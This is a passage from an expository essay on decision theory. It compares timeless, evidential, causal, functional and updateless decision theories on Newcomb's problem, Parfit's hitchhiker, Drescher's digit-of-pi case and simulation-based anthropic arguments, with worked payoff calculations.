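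She and her copy both cooperate. An evidential agent who hasn't yet worked out her own choice gets the same two numbers, as she did in the case where she and her duplicate each had a button.

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had reached this conclusion in the 1980s and called the reasoning behind it "superrationality". He argued that if a problem has one rational answer, then rational players who know each other to be rational should all expect to find it. They should therefore choose whatever is best for them when everybody chooses alike. Yudkowsky presented TDT as a formal version of this idea. It is also a more cautious one, since a timeless agent doesn't have to assume that all rational players think alike. Let m be the chance that the other player runs her computation, and let q be the chance that he cooperates if he doesn't:

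T(cooperate) = 5m + 5q(1 − m)

T(defect) = 1 + 5q(1 − m)

With these payoffs, she cooperates if m is above 0.2 and defects if it is below. She plays as a causal agent would against a stranger who decides by an unrelated method.

The commenter introduced the payoffs to challenge the theory. You submit a program to play the game against programs run by Omega, the superhuman predictor. Omega's programs are all timeless. They know which program you submitted, but each has only an even chance of facing yours rather than another timeless one. Suppose you submit a causal program, which always defects. A timeless program that cooperates gets 5 against another timeless program and 0 against yours, or 2.5 on average. If it defects, the other timeless programs defect too, and it gets 1. So the timeless programs cooperate, and yours gets 6. If you had submitted a timeless program, everyone would have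 cooperated and yours would have got 5. Even a timeless agent should therefore submit a causal program. This is awkward for the theory, because its followers are supposed never to want another way of deciding.

Yudkowsky answered that he had claimed this only for problems in which the other parties respond to what you decide. In this case they respond to whether and how your program's choice depends on theirs. He also wondered whether timeless programs might do better by always defecting when somebody submits a causal one, so that nobody would have a reason to submit one. That raises the question of who commits to a strategy first when everyone is predicting everyone else, which he listed as an open problem. The original claim survives with this restriction, but it doesn't cover many of the situations in which agents who can predict each other would meet.

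### What the theory leaves to judgement

To use the formula, the agent needs probabilities for the results of computations she hasn't finished. Assigning them was easy with the calculators, because she had two candidate answers and no reason to prefer either, but it is hard in general. Ordinary probability theory gives every truth of arithmetic a probability of 1, so we can't use it to work out how confident she should be about a sum she hasn't done. Yudkowsky offers no method, and suggests that for the time being we "ask a human mathematician".

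She must also judge which processes count as running her computation. Exact copies clearly do, but most predictors won't make them. Yudkowsky points out that a prediction can be reliable without repeating every step. When a teacher told the young Gauss to add up the numbers from 1 to 100, he saw at once that the answer was 5,050, without doing all the additions. A predictor can similarly leave out whatever doesn't affect the choice. If Andy sits in a green room and the simulated Andy sits in a blue one, they will very probably choose alike, provided Andy doesn't know that the real room is green.

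When the predictor is very accurate but not perfect, Yudkowsky draws an arrow from the agent's computation to the forecast, with a small chance of error. The arrow points that way because a change in how Andy thinks would change the forecast, but not the reverse. Yudkowsky calls this reasoning somewhat ad hoc and suspects that causal diagrams are the wrong tool for representing how mathematical facts bear on each other.

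A reader of the 2009 essays wondered whether the theory assumes its answer to Newcomb's problem by stipulating that the predictor's copy varies along with the agent's choice. Yudkowsky replied with the calculator example. If you have inspected both the agent and the predictor and still expect them to match, their choices must have a common source that you haven't observed, and the output of the computation is the natural candidate. This is a good reply for exact copies, but it helps much less with people who merely think in similar ways, because nobody can say in advance how much of the similarity belongs in the shared node.

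*Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* acknowledges gaps in how to build the diagram, especially when computations are only loosely correlated or when one reasons about another without simulating it. Yudkowsky's defence is that causal decision theorists simply assumed what would happen if an agent acted differently, while he at least used a mathematical theory to work it out. The gaps seldom show in philosophers' examples, because the philosopher also specifies what depends on what.

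### Drescher and the digit of pi

A variant of Newcomb's problem from Martin Gardner shows what a correct diagram must do. Box B is transparent and holds a slip of paper with a very large number on it. You win the million if the number is prime, but you can't test it. The predictor chose a prime number if and only if she expected you to take one box. Gardner observed that no act of will can turn a prime number into a composite one. Yudkowsky agrees, and would prefer people to say that decisions determine outcomes rather than change them.

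That choice of words doesn't settle what the agent should suppose. When she considers taking both boxes, she should suppose that the predictor would have written a different number, not that the same number would have had different factors. A diagram gives the right result if it has an arrow from her computation to the predictor's choice of number and no arrow from her computation to the laws of arithmetic.

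In February 2010, Drescher showed in *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)* that Yudkowsky's account of dependence could misplace the arrow representing dependence between computations. Drescher had asked what it meant for one computation to depend on another, and Yudkowsky had answered that a computation D depends on a computation C if supposing that C has a certain output lets us infer something new about the output of D.

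In Drescher's example, both boxes are transparent. The predictor uses an infallible simulator to work out whether you would take only the large box if you saw a million dollars in it. She also picks an enormous number i at random and computes whether the ith digit of pi is zero. She puts the million in the large box if either you would take only that box or the digit is zero, but not both. She tells you i, but you can't compute the digit, so you give it a 10% chance of being zero. You then see the million in the large box.

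Suppose you also care a great deal about the digit. In one commenter's version, you receive an extra billion dollars if it is zero. You know from the full box that exactly one of the two conditions holds. If you take only the large box, the digit can't be zero. If you take both, it must be. The digit therefore "depends" on your decision in Yudkowsky's sense, and the formula has you recalculate it:

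T(one box) = 1,000,000

T(two boxes) = 1,001,000 + 1,000,000,000

TDT, so defined, tells you to take both boxes in order to make a digit of pi equal to zero. But you have no influence over pi. The effect of being someone who takes both boxes from a full pair is that you probably won't see a full pair:

| If the large box is full, you take | Digit not zero (90%) | Digit zero (10%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
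| Only the large box | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $900,100 |
| Both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 | $101,000 |

The table leaves out the billion, which adds $100 million to both averages and so does not affect the comparison. It also assumes that you take both boxes if you find the large one empty.

One reader asked what was wrong with two-boxing here, since everyone who sees the million and takes both boxes turns out to have a zero digit. Drescher replied that over many trials the digit would be zero for a tenth of one-boxers and a tenth of two-boxers, but nine times as many one-boxers as two-boxers would find the million. The reader was reasoning as an evidential agent would after seeing the full box. The objection is damaging because it shows that a TDT agent reasons the same way. Yudkowsky wanted agents to follow arrows only downstream from their decisions, but he had defined dependence by what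 one can infer, and one can infer along an arrow in either direction.

### Repairs and replies

Yudkowsky accepted that this part of the theory was unfinished and suggested two ways to repair it, one of which was to draw a diagram of mathematics with arrows from each fact to the facts it makes true. Drescher doubted that such a diagram made sense. Another reader pointed out that in standard logic a false mathematical statement implies every statement, so you would learn nothing specific by supposing one were true.

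Yudkowsky preferred the other repair, which treats what you learn by reasoning differently from what you learn by looking. You know only from seeing the money that exactly one of the two conditions holds. The diagram should therefore show the full box as a physical event, with one arrow to it from the simulator and another from the digit. Changing your decision then changes the simulator and the box, but not the digit.

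Drescher didn't think the distinction could be maintained. Suppose a theorem-proving program reports that a conjecture is true. You have seen a physical screen, but you have surely also learned some mathematics by reasoning, even if a machine did the reasoning. Or suppose the predictor proves, from the laws of physics and the initial state of the universe, that the box contains a million, and tells you so while your eyes are closed. You then know by mathematics what you would otherwise have known by looking, and it would be strange if that changed which act was best.

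In response, Yudkowsky proposed that your decision controls something only if the correlation between them arises without anybody having already computed your decision. He wanted this rule to handle cases where Omega tells you that you and Agent X will make the same choice in a Prisoner's Dilemma. X might be your copy, but it might also be a piece of paper with "Defect" written on it, and Omega might have noticed that you are going to defect. Cooperating with the paper gains you nothing, and under Yudkowsky's rule Omega's report doesn't make the paper depend on you, because Omega discovered the match by computing your choice first.

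Several readers thought one should cooperate anyway. They argued that if Omega is right, you will get either 5 for mutual cooperation or 1 for mutual defection, and 5 is better. An evidential agent reasons this way, but the reasoning fails with a piece of paper, which will still have "Defect" written on it if she cooperates. TDT and EDT do recommend different choices here, but the difference depends on a rule that Yudkowsky introduced while thinking aloud in a comment thread and that he himself described as looking a bit ad hoc.

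Wei Dai, who was developing an alternative called updateless decision theory, had a simpler solution to the problem with the digit of pi. He wrote the scenario as a short program in which the predictor and the player both call the player's decision procedure. He then asked which procedure would get the highest average payoff when the program ran, without first taking into account that the player sees the money. This is the calculation in the table above, with the billion included, and it favours taking one box. The problem doesn't arise because your decision tells you nothing about the digit before you look.

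Drescher was impressed, but he thought the difficulty remained in another form. The same story could be written as a program in which the predictor calls a fixed routine that happens to give the same answer as yours. If you imagine deciding differently, the predictor's routine stays the same, and two-boxing pays more. Both programs fit the physical facts and give the same payoff for whatever you actually choose. They differ in what would have happened if you had chosen otherwise, which a decision theory is supposed to tell you. Ignoring what you have seen keeps pi out of your control, but it doesn't determine which other processes you do control.

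### Supposing what is logically impossible

Philosophers and logicians call a supposition such as "if 678 × 987 were 669,168" a counterpossible, and writers on decision theory usually call it a logical counterfactual. Drescher's objection showed that TDT needed a theory of such suppositions.

Later in 2010, Vladimir Slepnev and others tried to do without intervention. Their agent has its own source code and that of its world. It looks for proofs of statements like "if this program outputs a, the payoff is u", and takes the act with the highest payoff it can prove. This works in Newcomb's problem, where the agent can prove that one-boxing leads to the million. But in logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its first part is false. An agent choosing between $5 and $10 might find a proof that it would get nothing by taking the $10, and so take the $5. The statement it proved is then true,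 because it didn't take the $10. Such proofs can exist for some agents, and researchers had to add special rules to keep them from affecting the choice.

Assigning probabilities to unfinished computations proved easier. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues described the logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it runs. No efficiently computable strategy for betting at those probabilities can make unlimited profits at limited risk. An agent with such an algorithm could assign a sensible probability to 678 × 987 being 669,186 before doing the multiplication. It would still not know what to hold fixed when it supposed that its own computation had a different output from its actual one.

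*Functional Decision Theory* (2017) left that question open. It replaces Yudkowsky's abstract computation with a decision function and takes as given the diagram of what depends on that function. Anyone applying the theory to a new case must therefore still decide what else would have been different if their decision had been different.

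## Conditioning or intervening on the computation, 2009 to 2023

Wei Dai had already published a similar theory when *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* appeared in 2009. He concluded that Yudkowsky's was a "causal" timeless decision theory and his own an "evidential" one. In both, the agent supposes that her computation has a certain output and asks what would follow. Yudkowsky's agent intervenes to set the output, while Dai's takes "my program has this output" as a provisional axiom and revises all her other probabilities to match, including those of mathematical statements. Dai thought his approach was simpler and asked what advantage the causal version had.

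An agent who follows EDT can accept the node that Yudkowsky's TDT uses for the output of her computation, since it only describes something she is uncertain about. If conditioning on that node gives the same answers as intervening on it, she doesn't need the rest of TDT.

### When the two give the same answer

A causal diagram gives the probability of a complete state of affairs as a product, with one factor for each node. The factor is the probability of that node's value given the values of its parents. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, define intervening on a node as deleting its factor from the product. Let C be the output of the agent's computation, c a particular output, and g the values of C's parents. Let K be the product of the factors for every node except C. The probability of a state of affairs in which C has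 the value c is then:

Intervening on C: K

Conditioning on C: K × P(c | g) / P(c)

The extra fraction in the second line measures how strongly the output is evidence about its causes. If C has no parents, there is no g and the fraction is P(c)/P(c) = 1, so the two lines are equal.

Suppose an agent facing Newcomb's problem is 60% sure that her computation will output "one box", and the predictor is 90% accurate whatever the computation outputs.

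| | Million in box B | Box B empty |
|---|---|---|
| Output is "one box" | 54% | 6% |
| Output is "two boxes" | 4% | 36% |

If she conditions on "one box", she keeps only the top row, and the chance of the million is 54/60, or 90%. If she intervenes, she again gets 90%, because the node has no incoming arrow to cut. A causal agent intervenes on her physical act, which does have an incoming arrow. She cuts that arrow, so her chance of the million is 58% whichever act she considers.

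She will usually also know other things, such as her own desires and the layout of the problem, which are the s in the formula for timeless value. A node without parents is independent of everything that isn't downstream of it, so s doesn't affect the result as long as s doesn't depend on C.

EDT has her condition on what she does, not on what her computation outputs. But suppose she is certain that she will carry out whatever it outputs. Then "I take one box" and "my computation outputs 'one box'" are true in exactly the same cases, apart from some to which she gives no probability at all. So for an act a and an outcome o:

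P(o | I do a, s) = P(o | C = a, s) = P(o | do(C = a), s)

The first expression appears in the evidential formula and the last in the timeless formula, so V(a) = T(a). The proof requires that the agent is certain of everything upstream of her output, has observed nothing downstream of it, is sure she will carry it out, and gives each option a nonzero probability of being chosen.

Where these hold, an evidential agent can make both choices that Yudkowsky finds people want. She takes one box for the reason just given. In the gum case, she knows her desires and how she reasons, but not yet what she will conclude. If that knowledge leaves her 50% sure that she has the gene, supposing that she chews doesn't change that, because no arrow runs from the gene to the result of a given computation. She therefore gets the same figures as the causal agent, and chews.

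*Functional Decision Theory* concedes much of this. It says that EDT can use the tickle defence in the smoking version of the gum case and "rightfully claim abuse", because the case requires agents not to know their own desires and to live among people who decide differently from them. The paper recommends that philosophers abandon the case.

### Where they come apart

Suppose the gum gene doesn't affect a carrier's reasoning but sometimes overrides her decision. When a carrier decides against gum, there is a 20% chance that she chews it anyway, and she can't tell when this has happened. Half the population carries the gene, and beforehand she thinks she is equally likely to decide either way. Then 60% of carriers chew and 50% of non-carriers do. Chewing raises the probability of the gene to 54.5%, and abstaining lowers it to 44.4%.

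| Chance of death | Gum | No gum |
|---|---|---|
| Conditioning on the act | 52.2% | 50.1% |
| Conditioning on the output | 48.5% | 54.0% |
| Intervening on the output | 48.5% | 54.0% |

The gene causes both the act and death, so an agent who conditions on the act abstains. But the gene doesn't cause the output of the agent's computation, so an agent who conditions on that output chews, as a timeless agent does. An evidentialist could say that she really chooses a decision, and should condition on the decision instead of the act. Jeffrey had already distinguished decisions from acts when he introduced ratifiability. Conditioning on the decision amends EDT without introducing an intervention.

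*Functional Decision Theory* gives an odder case of the same kind. An agent can take $1 or $100. There is a minute chance that a cosmic ray will make her do the opposite of what she would otherwise have done, in which case she needs a $1,000 hospital check-up. If she follows evidential decision theory and is nearly certain that she will take the $1, she regards taking the $100 as a sign that a ray has hit her. She therefore takes the $1, as she expected.

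If the chance of a ray is one in a million, she takes the $100 unless her initial probability of deciding to was below about nine in a million. It is hard to see how a reasonable person would start with a probability that low. Conditioning on the output again removes the difficulty, as long as she gives "$100" a nonzero probability. If she gives it zero, the conditional probability is undefined, but an intervention still works because it doesn't divide by P(c). Everitt and colleagues exclude such cases by requiring that the agent's model give every act a nonzero probability in advance.

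The next difficulty concerns facts upstream of the computation. One reply to Dai mentioned an example of Drescher's about crossing a street. A pedestrian who crosses only after checking that the road is clear can truthfully say that if she crosses, no car is coming, but that doesn't justify crossing without looking. Knowing her inputs is enough to avoid the mistake in this case, because once she has seen a car, the thought that she might cross is no evidence that the road is clear.

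An unfinished calculation is harder to handle because its result isn't one of her inputs. Suppose a box pays $100 if 678 × 987 is 669,186 and nothing if it is 669,168, and she can take $60 instead. She thinks the two answers are equally likely and expects to do the multiplication before she chooses.

| | The box | The $60 |
|---|---|---|
| Conditioning on the output | $100 | $60 |
| Intervening on the output | $50 | $60 |

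If Dai's agent takes "my program outputs 'box'" as an axiom, she can infer that the product is 669,186, since otherwise she would have taken the $60. She then values the box at $100. Yudkowsky's agent cuts the arrow from the product to her output, so she infers nothing about the product and values the box at $50. That is the right value for someone who might take the box now, without multiplying. But an evidential agent who knows she is choosing without multiplying also values the box at $50, because her choice then has nothing to do with the product. She arrives at $100 only if she believes she will multiply first, so conditioning misleads her only if she is mistaken about how she is deciding.

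Drescher's agent with seven options is in a similar position. She inferred that if she picked option 6, it would have to be worth at least 7. But if she is certain that option 6 is worth 6, she stays certain when she conditions on picking it, because conditioning never lowers a probability of 1. If she thinks she could make a mistake, she should conclude from picking option 6 that she has made one.

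The two methods disagree more deeply about agents who resemble each other without running the same computation. Suppose you play the Prisoner's Dilemma with the same payoffs as before. Each player gets 5 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 6 and the other gets 0. The other player's program is quite different from yours, but you and the other player have made the same choice 80% of the time in a long series of similar games.

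V(cooperate) = 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 0 = 4

V(defect) = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 6 = 2

The evidential agent cooperates, as she would for any rate of agreement above 60%. A timeless agent defects, as a causal agent would, if the diagram has no arrow or shared node between the two programs' outputs, because she then gives the other player the same probability of cooperating whichever option she chooses.

*Functional Decision Theory* supports the timeless side with an example of two calculators, one in Paris and one in Tokyo, that both happen to be pink. If the owner in Paris had bought a green one, the one in Tokyo would still have been pink. An evidential agent has no reason to deny this, since she already knows the colour of the calculator in Tokyo and has no reason to expect the coincidence to hold in new cases. The dispute is only about correlations that she expects to continue, and these require an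 explanation of why the programs agree. If they agree because both approximate the same piece of reasoning, a timeless theorist will probably want a shared node, and then the timeless agent may cooperate too. The evidential agent can act on the 80% without knowing the explanation. Evidentialists and their critics have argued since Nozick about whether that is an advantage or a fault.

### Observations that depend on the decision

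In Parfit's hitchhiker, the traveller's arrival in the city depends on her decision whether to pay the driver. There are at least four ways to calculate the value of paying, using the same figures as before.

| | Pay | Refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Condition on the output and on being in the city | $999,900 | $1,000,000 |
| Set the output, then condition on being in the city | $999,900 | $1,000,000 |
| Set the output and recalculate whether she reaches the city | $989,901 | $10,000 |
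| Condition on the output, with the probabilities she had in the desert | $989,901 | $10,000 |

EDT uses the top row. TDT uses the third, since *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* tells the agent to recompute anything she already knows that depends on her output. The first two rows agree with each other, and so do the last two. The difference between TDT and EDT here therefore comes from whether the agent keeps her observation while she compares her options, not from whether she conditions or intervenes.

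A 2009 reply to Dai came close to this. It gave the hitchhiker as a case for the causal approach, but added that the causal and evidential approaches might not differ at all in Dai's theory, which never updates on observations.

Dai had set out that theory, updateless decision theory, in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). The agent has a program S and receives an input X, which contains all her memories and perceptions. She cares about a list of programs, each describing a way the universe might be, and some of them run S as a part. For each possible output, she estimates how these programs would run if S gave that output on receiving X. She then chooses the output with the highest expected utility. The estimates come from a "mathematical intuition subroutine", which Dai left as an open problem.

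Seeing X determines which of S's outputs she is choosing, but doesn't change the weight she gives to any of the programs. She can ignore a program if it never runs S on X and nothing in it depends logically on that output, because it comes out the same whatever she chooses.

Such an agent can still act as if she had learned from what she sees. Dai gave the example of somebody drawing balls, without replacement, from an urn that holds five red and five white ones. Before each draw, the agent states a probability of red and receives a score that rewards accuracy. Judged in advance, the plan with the best average score over all possible orders of the balls is to state the fraction of the remaining balls that are red, which is 4/9 after one red ball. Someone who updated on each draw would state the same probabilities.

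### Moving the intervention back from the act

Some causal theorists have reached one-boxing without giving up intervention or bringing in logic. Spohn had been a convinced two-boxer since 1976, but by *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (2012) he had come to think that "if irrationality is rewarded, what can we do?" was a self-pitying answer to why two-boxers aren't rich.

Spohn starts with Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A scientist offers you $10,000 if, by midnight, you intend to drink a toxin at noon tomorrow that would make you ill for a few hours. She reads your intention with a brain scanner, and the payment doesn't depend on whether you drink. By noon the scan is over, so you will have no reason to drink. Knowing this, you seem unable to form the intention tonight. Spohn replies that this treats the decision as something that happens at noon. If you really decide before midnight, your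 decision is a cause of both the reading and the drinking. You are then choosing between $10,000 with some nausea and neither, and you should decide to drink.

Spohn treats Newcomb's problem the same way. Eells had placed the common cause of the prediction and the act before your state of mind when you decide. Spohn suggests that the decision itself is the common cause. Deciding to take one box then makes the million likely by ordinary causation, so a causal theorist should take one box.

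He still thinks that someone who wants to smoke because of a gene should smoke, since the gene causes the cancer and the desire doesn't. But if the desire to smoke caused cancer by some route other than smoking, a rational person would do best not to have the desire, and so not to smoke.

Spohn admits that timing is a difficulty, because most people hear about the boxes only after the prediction, so their decision seems to come too late to cause it. He answers that a rational person may have been committed to one box all along without ever having thought about it, just as you have long believed that there are no polar bears in Africa. He says this is perhaps the weak part of his account, and it is weak for anyone who is really undecided when she reaches the boxes. TDT doesn't have this problem, because the output of a computation has no date, and a prediction can depend on it before the agent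 has worked it out. Spohn's argument also doesn't obviously help with a distant duplicate, since a decision in your head doesn't cause what the duplicate does. *Unboxing the Concepts in Newcomb's Paradox* replies to Spohn with a different argument for taking one box, in which the agent adds non-causal knowledge to her causal model.

Functional decision theory (FDT), TDT's successor, moves the intervention to a mathematical function. *Functional Decision Theory* tells the agent to choose the act a that maximises:

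E[V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)]

E is the expected value, and V is how much she values the outcome. P is her probabilities, G is the diagram of what depends on what, and x is what she has observed. FDT(P, G, x) is the theory's output given those three inputs. The formula therefore contains a term for its own result, but this is harmless because an agent can have a variable for a result without knowing its value.

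A causal agent conditions on what she observes, whereas a functional agent changes which output she sets. In the hitchhiker case, a functional agent in the city sets the output of her decision function for the input "I am in the city", without treating it as certain that she gets there. Here this has the same effect as Yudkowsky's instruction to recompute what she has seen.

FDT also covers agents who can't see their own desires, which TDT as Yudkowsky described it in 2009 did not. In the smoking case, people with the lesion like smoking and people without it don't. The agent doesn't know which set of values she has, so she doesn't know which of two decision functions she is running. If the function that goes with liking cigarettes outputs "smoke", this doesn't affect who has the lesion, but it adds the pleasure of smoking, worth $1,000, if she has the lesion. If she has the lesion with probability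 p, smoking is worth p × $1,000 more than refraining, so she smokes. By the equivalence result, conditioning on that function's output would give the same answer, since nothing in the diagram lies upstream of it. The answer would change if she conditioned on her act instead.

A footnote in *Functional Decision Theory* considers an evidential version of FDT, in which the agent conditions on the output of the function instead of intervening on it. The footnote sets this version aside because conditioning on any output except the actual one means conditioning on a false logical statement, and nobody has defined conditional probabilities for such statements. *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, by Soares and Fallenstein, describes one approach that uses diagrams and another that searches for proofs. But intervening requires the diagram G, and *Functional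 Decision Theory* calls working out how to find it perhaps the largest open problem in the field. The missing definition also matters less for an agent who hasn't finished deciding, since she can give each possible output a positive probability.

### Six theories

MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, sort decision theories by two separate questions. The first is how the agent supposes that she makes a given choice. She may condition on it (evidential), intervene on it in a diagram of physical causes (causal), or intervene on it in a diagram that also shows what follows logically from it (functional). The second is whether she takes her observations as given. An "updateful" agent conditions on what she has observed and chooses an act, while an "updateless" agent doesn't condition on it and chooses a decision rule,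 which specifies an act for every observation she might make.

In the table, U is utility, D is the act, R is the decision rule, and O is what the agent has observed. "Transparent boxes" is Newcomb's problem with the contents of box B visible, and the verdict is for an agent who sees the million.

| Theory | Expected utility | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Duplicate in a Prisoner's Dilemma |
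|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | E[U given D, O] | One box | Two boxes | Cooperate |
| CDT | E[U given do(D), O] | Two boxes | Two boxes | Defect |
| Updateful FDT | E[U given do(D), O], logical diagram | One box | Two boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | E[U given R] | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | E[U given do(R)] | One box | One box | Defect |
| FDT | E[U given do(R)], logical diagram | One box | One box | Cooperate |

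Updateless CDT takes one box because the prediction is a physical effect of the agent's rule. It defects against a duplicate because changing the agent's rule has no physical effect on the duplicate's. In the logical diagram, an intervention changes their shared source code wherever it runs, so a functional agent expects the duplicate to change too. An evidential agent doesn't have to choose between the two diagrams because, as MacDermott and colleagues point out, evidence about what you decide here and now is also evidence about what agents like you decide in situations like this, and vice versa.

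To become updateless, the agent has to choose a rule instead of an act and also stop conditioning on what she has seen. The first change makes hardly any difference without the second. Everitt and colleagues had found something related when they identified two natural ways to extend EDT to agents who act repeatedly. An "action-evidential" agent treats only her next act as evidence, while a "policy-evidential" agent also treats the rest of her plan as evidence.

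Their example has a parasite that makes people want to pet cats. The agent can pay a doctor to test for it and remove it, and later she may meet a kitten. The policy-evidential agent notes that she wouldn't pet a kitten if she met one, takes this as a sign that she is healthy, and doesn't see the doctor. The action-evidential agent draws no conclusion about the parasite until she meets a kitten, so she sees the doctor. CDT has only one extension, because setting your future acts by intervention gives no evidence about anything that came before them. The policy-evidential agent's reasoning looks like a case of managing the news, and it doesn't help her with the hitchhiker either. Both kinds of agent condition on everything that has happened so far, so neither would want to pay once in the city. Neither can plan to pay beforehand, because they may adopt only plans they would still want to carry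 out when the time came.

TDT doesn't fit neatly into any of the six rows. It belongs with the functional theories, because the agent intervenes on the output of a computation. MacDermott and colleagues had not seen an updateful version of FDT before, and TDT, which dates from 2009, isn't one, since a TDT agent pays the driver and would take only one of the two transparent boxes. TDT gives the same verdicts as FDT on all three problems in the table.

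But TDT isn't fully updateless. The agent recomputes only what depends on her output and conditions on everything else. In Dai's main example, Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks you for $100. If it lands tails, Omega gives you $10,000, provided it predicts that you would have paid after heads. Before the toss, being someone who pays is worth 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $4,950. Once the coin has landed heads, the 2009 formula keeps that result fixed because it doesn't depend on your decision, so paying loses $100 and you refuse. Dai's agent pays, and so do the updateless agents in the table.

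TDT agrees with ordinary EDT on Newcomb's problem and on the duplicate, but differs on transparent boxes, the hitchhiker and the letter about termites. An evidential agent who receives the letter pays, while a timeless agent with the right diagram ignores it. MacDermott and colleagues think that updateful FDT would "intuitively" refuse to pay too, but their formula doesn't settle this. If the agent sets her output to "pay" and then conditions on having received the letter, she concludes that there are no termites, so she pays, as an evidential agent does. She refuses only if she first conditions on the letter and then keeps her opinion about the termites fixed while she intervenes.

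Updateless EDT and FDT agree on every problem in the table. MacDermott and colleagues think the two differ only on cases like the smoking lesion, which some philosophers doubt are well defined. They consider updateless EDT "probably an adequate substitute" for FDT. They don't accept Dai's own label for his theory and count it as functional, because it seems to recommend smoking where updateless EDT wouldn't.

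The theories also differ in what an agent must know to use them. An EDT agent only needs to watch similar agents in the same situation and record what they saw, what they did and how they fared. A CDT agent needs an experiment in which somebody assigns the acts at random and no predictor can foresee the assignment. MacDermott and colleagues say that nobody can yet describe, even in principle, how to collect the information an FDT agent needs.

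## The evidential agent who may be the predictor's simulation, 2005 to 2024

In Parfit's hitchhiker and in Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, an evidential agent does worse than a timeless one. Once she is in the city or sees the million, she treats that as settled, and nothing she does is evidence against it. But a predictor might simulate the agent in detail and watch what the simulation chooses. The simulated agent would see the same city or million, so an agent who saw either couldn't tell whether she was the real one. Centred worlds represent this uncertainty, which can change what an evidential agent should do.

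### A copy inside the forecast

Aaronson (2005), in *Dude, it's like you read my mind*, used this idea to defend taking one box without believing that the future affects the past. He imagines a player who remembers a camp counsellor, Andrew, scolding him for hiding candy bars. The player counts the letters in "Camp Kirkville, Andrew, candy bar", gets 27, and takes one box because 27 and 1 are both odd. To foresee that choice, a predictor would need the player's memories and have to follow the same train of thought. Aaronson therefore counts anything that can predict you perfectly as another copy of you, and concludes that you can't know whether you are the original.

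*Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (Neal 2006) presents the same conclusion, which Neal had reached independently in a paper that the journal *Mind* rejected some twenty years earlier. He would find the case for taking both boxes convincing, except that philosophers have overlooked how the predictor makes its prediction. The only plausible method he can see is to measure the player's brain and simulate what it will do. If having a mind depends on how a brain works and not on what it is made of, the simulation is a conscious person, and the player can't know that they aren't the simulation.

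This gives a causal agent a reason to take one box. Let s be her probability that she is the simulation, and suppose she cares only about how much money the real player gets. If she is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in box B. If she is the real player, it costs her $1,000:

U(one box) − U(two boxes) = s × 1,000,000 − (1 − s) × 1,000

The difference is positive when s is above 1 in 1,001. In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) put the advantage of taking one box at $499,500 for an agent who thinks she is equally likely to be the simulation or the real agent.

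Neal adds that imagining a friend who can see into box B no longer reliably supports taking both boxes. If you are the simulation, there may be no friend looking into the box, and if there is one who understands the situation, he will tell you to take only box B.

The argument depends on what a simulated player wants. Neal supposes that she sympathises with the real player, or that both of them meant to give the money to charity. Aaronson told a reader that the simulated player's goal is, by assumption, still to maximise what the real one earns. If each player cares only about herself, the simulated one has nothing to gain, because the predictor may switch her off as soon as she has chosen. A causal agent then needs to consider only the possibility that she is real, in which case taking both boxes earns her $1,000 more than taking one.

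### A full box in plain sight

The simulation makes a difference to an evidential agent when the boxes are transparent, but not when they are opaque, because then she takes one box anyway. Suppose the predictor simulates how the agent would respond to seeing a million dollars in box B, and puts the million there only if the simulated agent takes box B alone. A real player who finds box B empty takes the $1,000. Suppose also that the agent sees a million in box B, cares about the real player's money, and is sure that she and her counterpart would respond to seeing the million in the same way.

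| | Real box B | Who sees a million | Real player gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| I take box B only | Full | The simulation and the real player | $1,000,000 |
| I take both boxes | Empty | The simulation only | $1,000 |

If she takes both boxes, so does the simulation, and the predictor leaves the real box empty. In that case only the simulation sees a million, so she must be the simulation. Taking one box is worth $1,000,000 to her and taking both is worth $1,000. An evidential agent who was sure she was real would compare $1,000,000 with $1,001,000 and take both.

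Under these assumptions, an agent who reaches for the second box can soundly infer that the money in front of her isn't real, strange as that is. The inference doesn't need a perfect predictor. Suppose the predictor misreads the result of the simulation 1% of the time and so wrongly fills or empties the box. With the minimal reference class, which rules out only worlds where nobody has the agent's evidence, taking one box is worth 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = $990,010, and taking both is worth 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,001,000 = $11,000.

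An evidential agent who values only her own payout also takes one box. If she takes one box, she is equally likely to be the real player, who gets the million, or the simulation, who gets nothing, so her expected payout is $500,000. If she takes both, she is certainly the simulation and gets nothing.

If a causal agent who cares about the real payout expects to take both boxes whenever she sees a million, then on seeing a million she must conclude that she is the simulation, since the real player will never see one. She should then take one box, contrary to her expectation, to get the real player a million. She can therefore settle only on taking one box. A selfish causal agent can't settle on one box, because she would then have an even chance of being real and would want the extra $1,000.

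Parfit's hitchhiker works the same way if the driver simulates the traveller's arrival in the city. Suppose the driver acts on the result 99% of the time and does the opposite otherwise. A simulated traveller sees the city whether or not the real one ever gets there, so with the minimal class, seeing the city rules nothing out. A traveller who cares about the real one's fate therefore keeps the probabilities she had in the desert. Paying has an expected value of $989,901 and refusing $10,000, so she pays without needing a blindfold.

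An evidential agent who thinks she may be the simulation can even do better than Yudkowsky's timeless agent. In Wei Dai's coin-toss case, a timeless agent won't pay Omega the $100 once she knows that the coin landed heads. But suppose that after tails, Omega decides whether to hand over the $10,000 by simulating the agent and telling the simulation that the coin landed heads. An agent who hears "heads" could then be the real person after heads or the simulation after tails. If she cares about the real person's money, paying has an expected value of $4,950 and refusing has an expected value of zero, just as before the toss, so an evidential agent pays. A timeless agent who took this possibility seriously would pay too, but because she doubted where she was, not because she sets the output of a computation.

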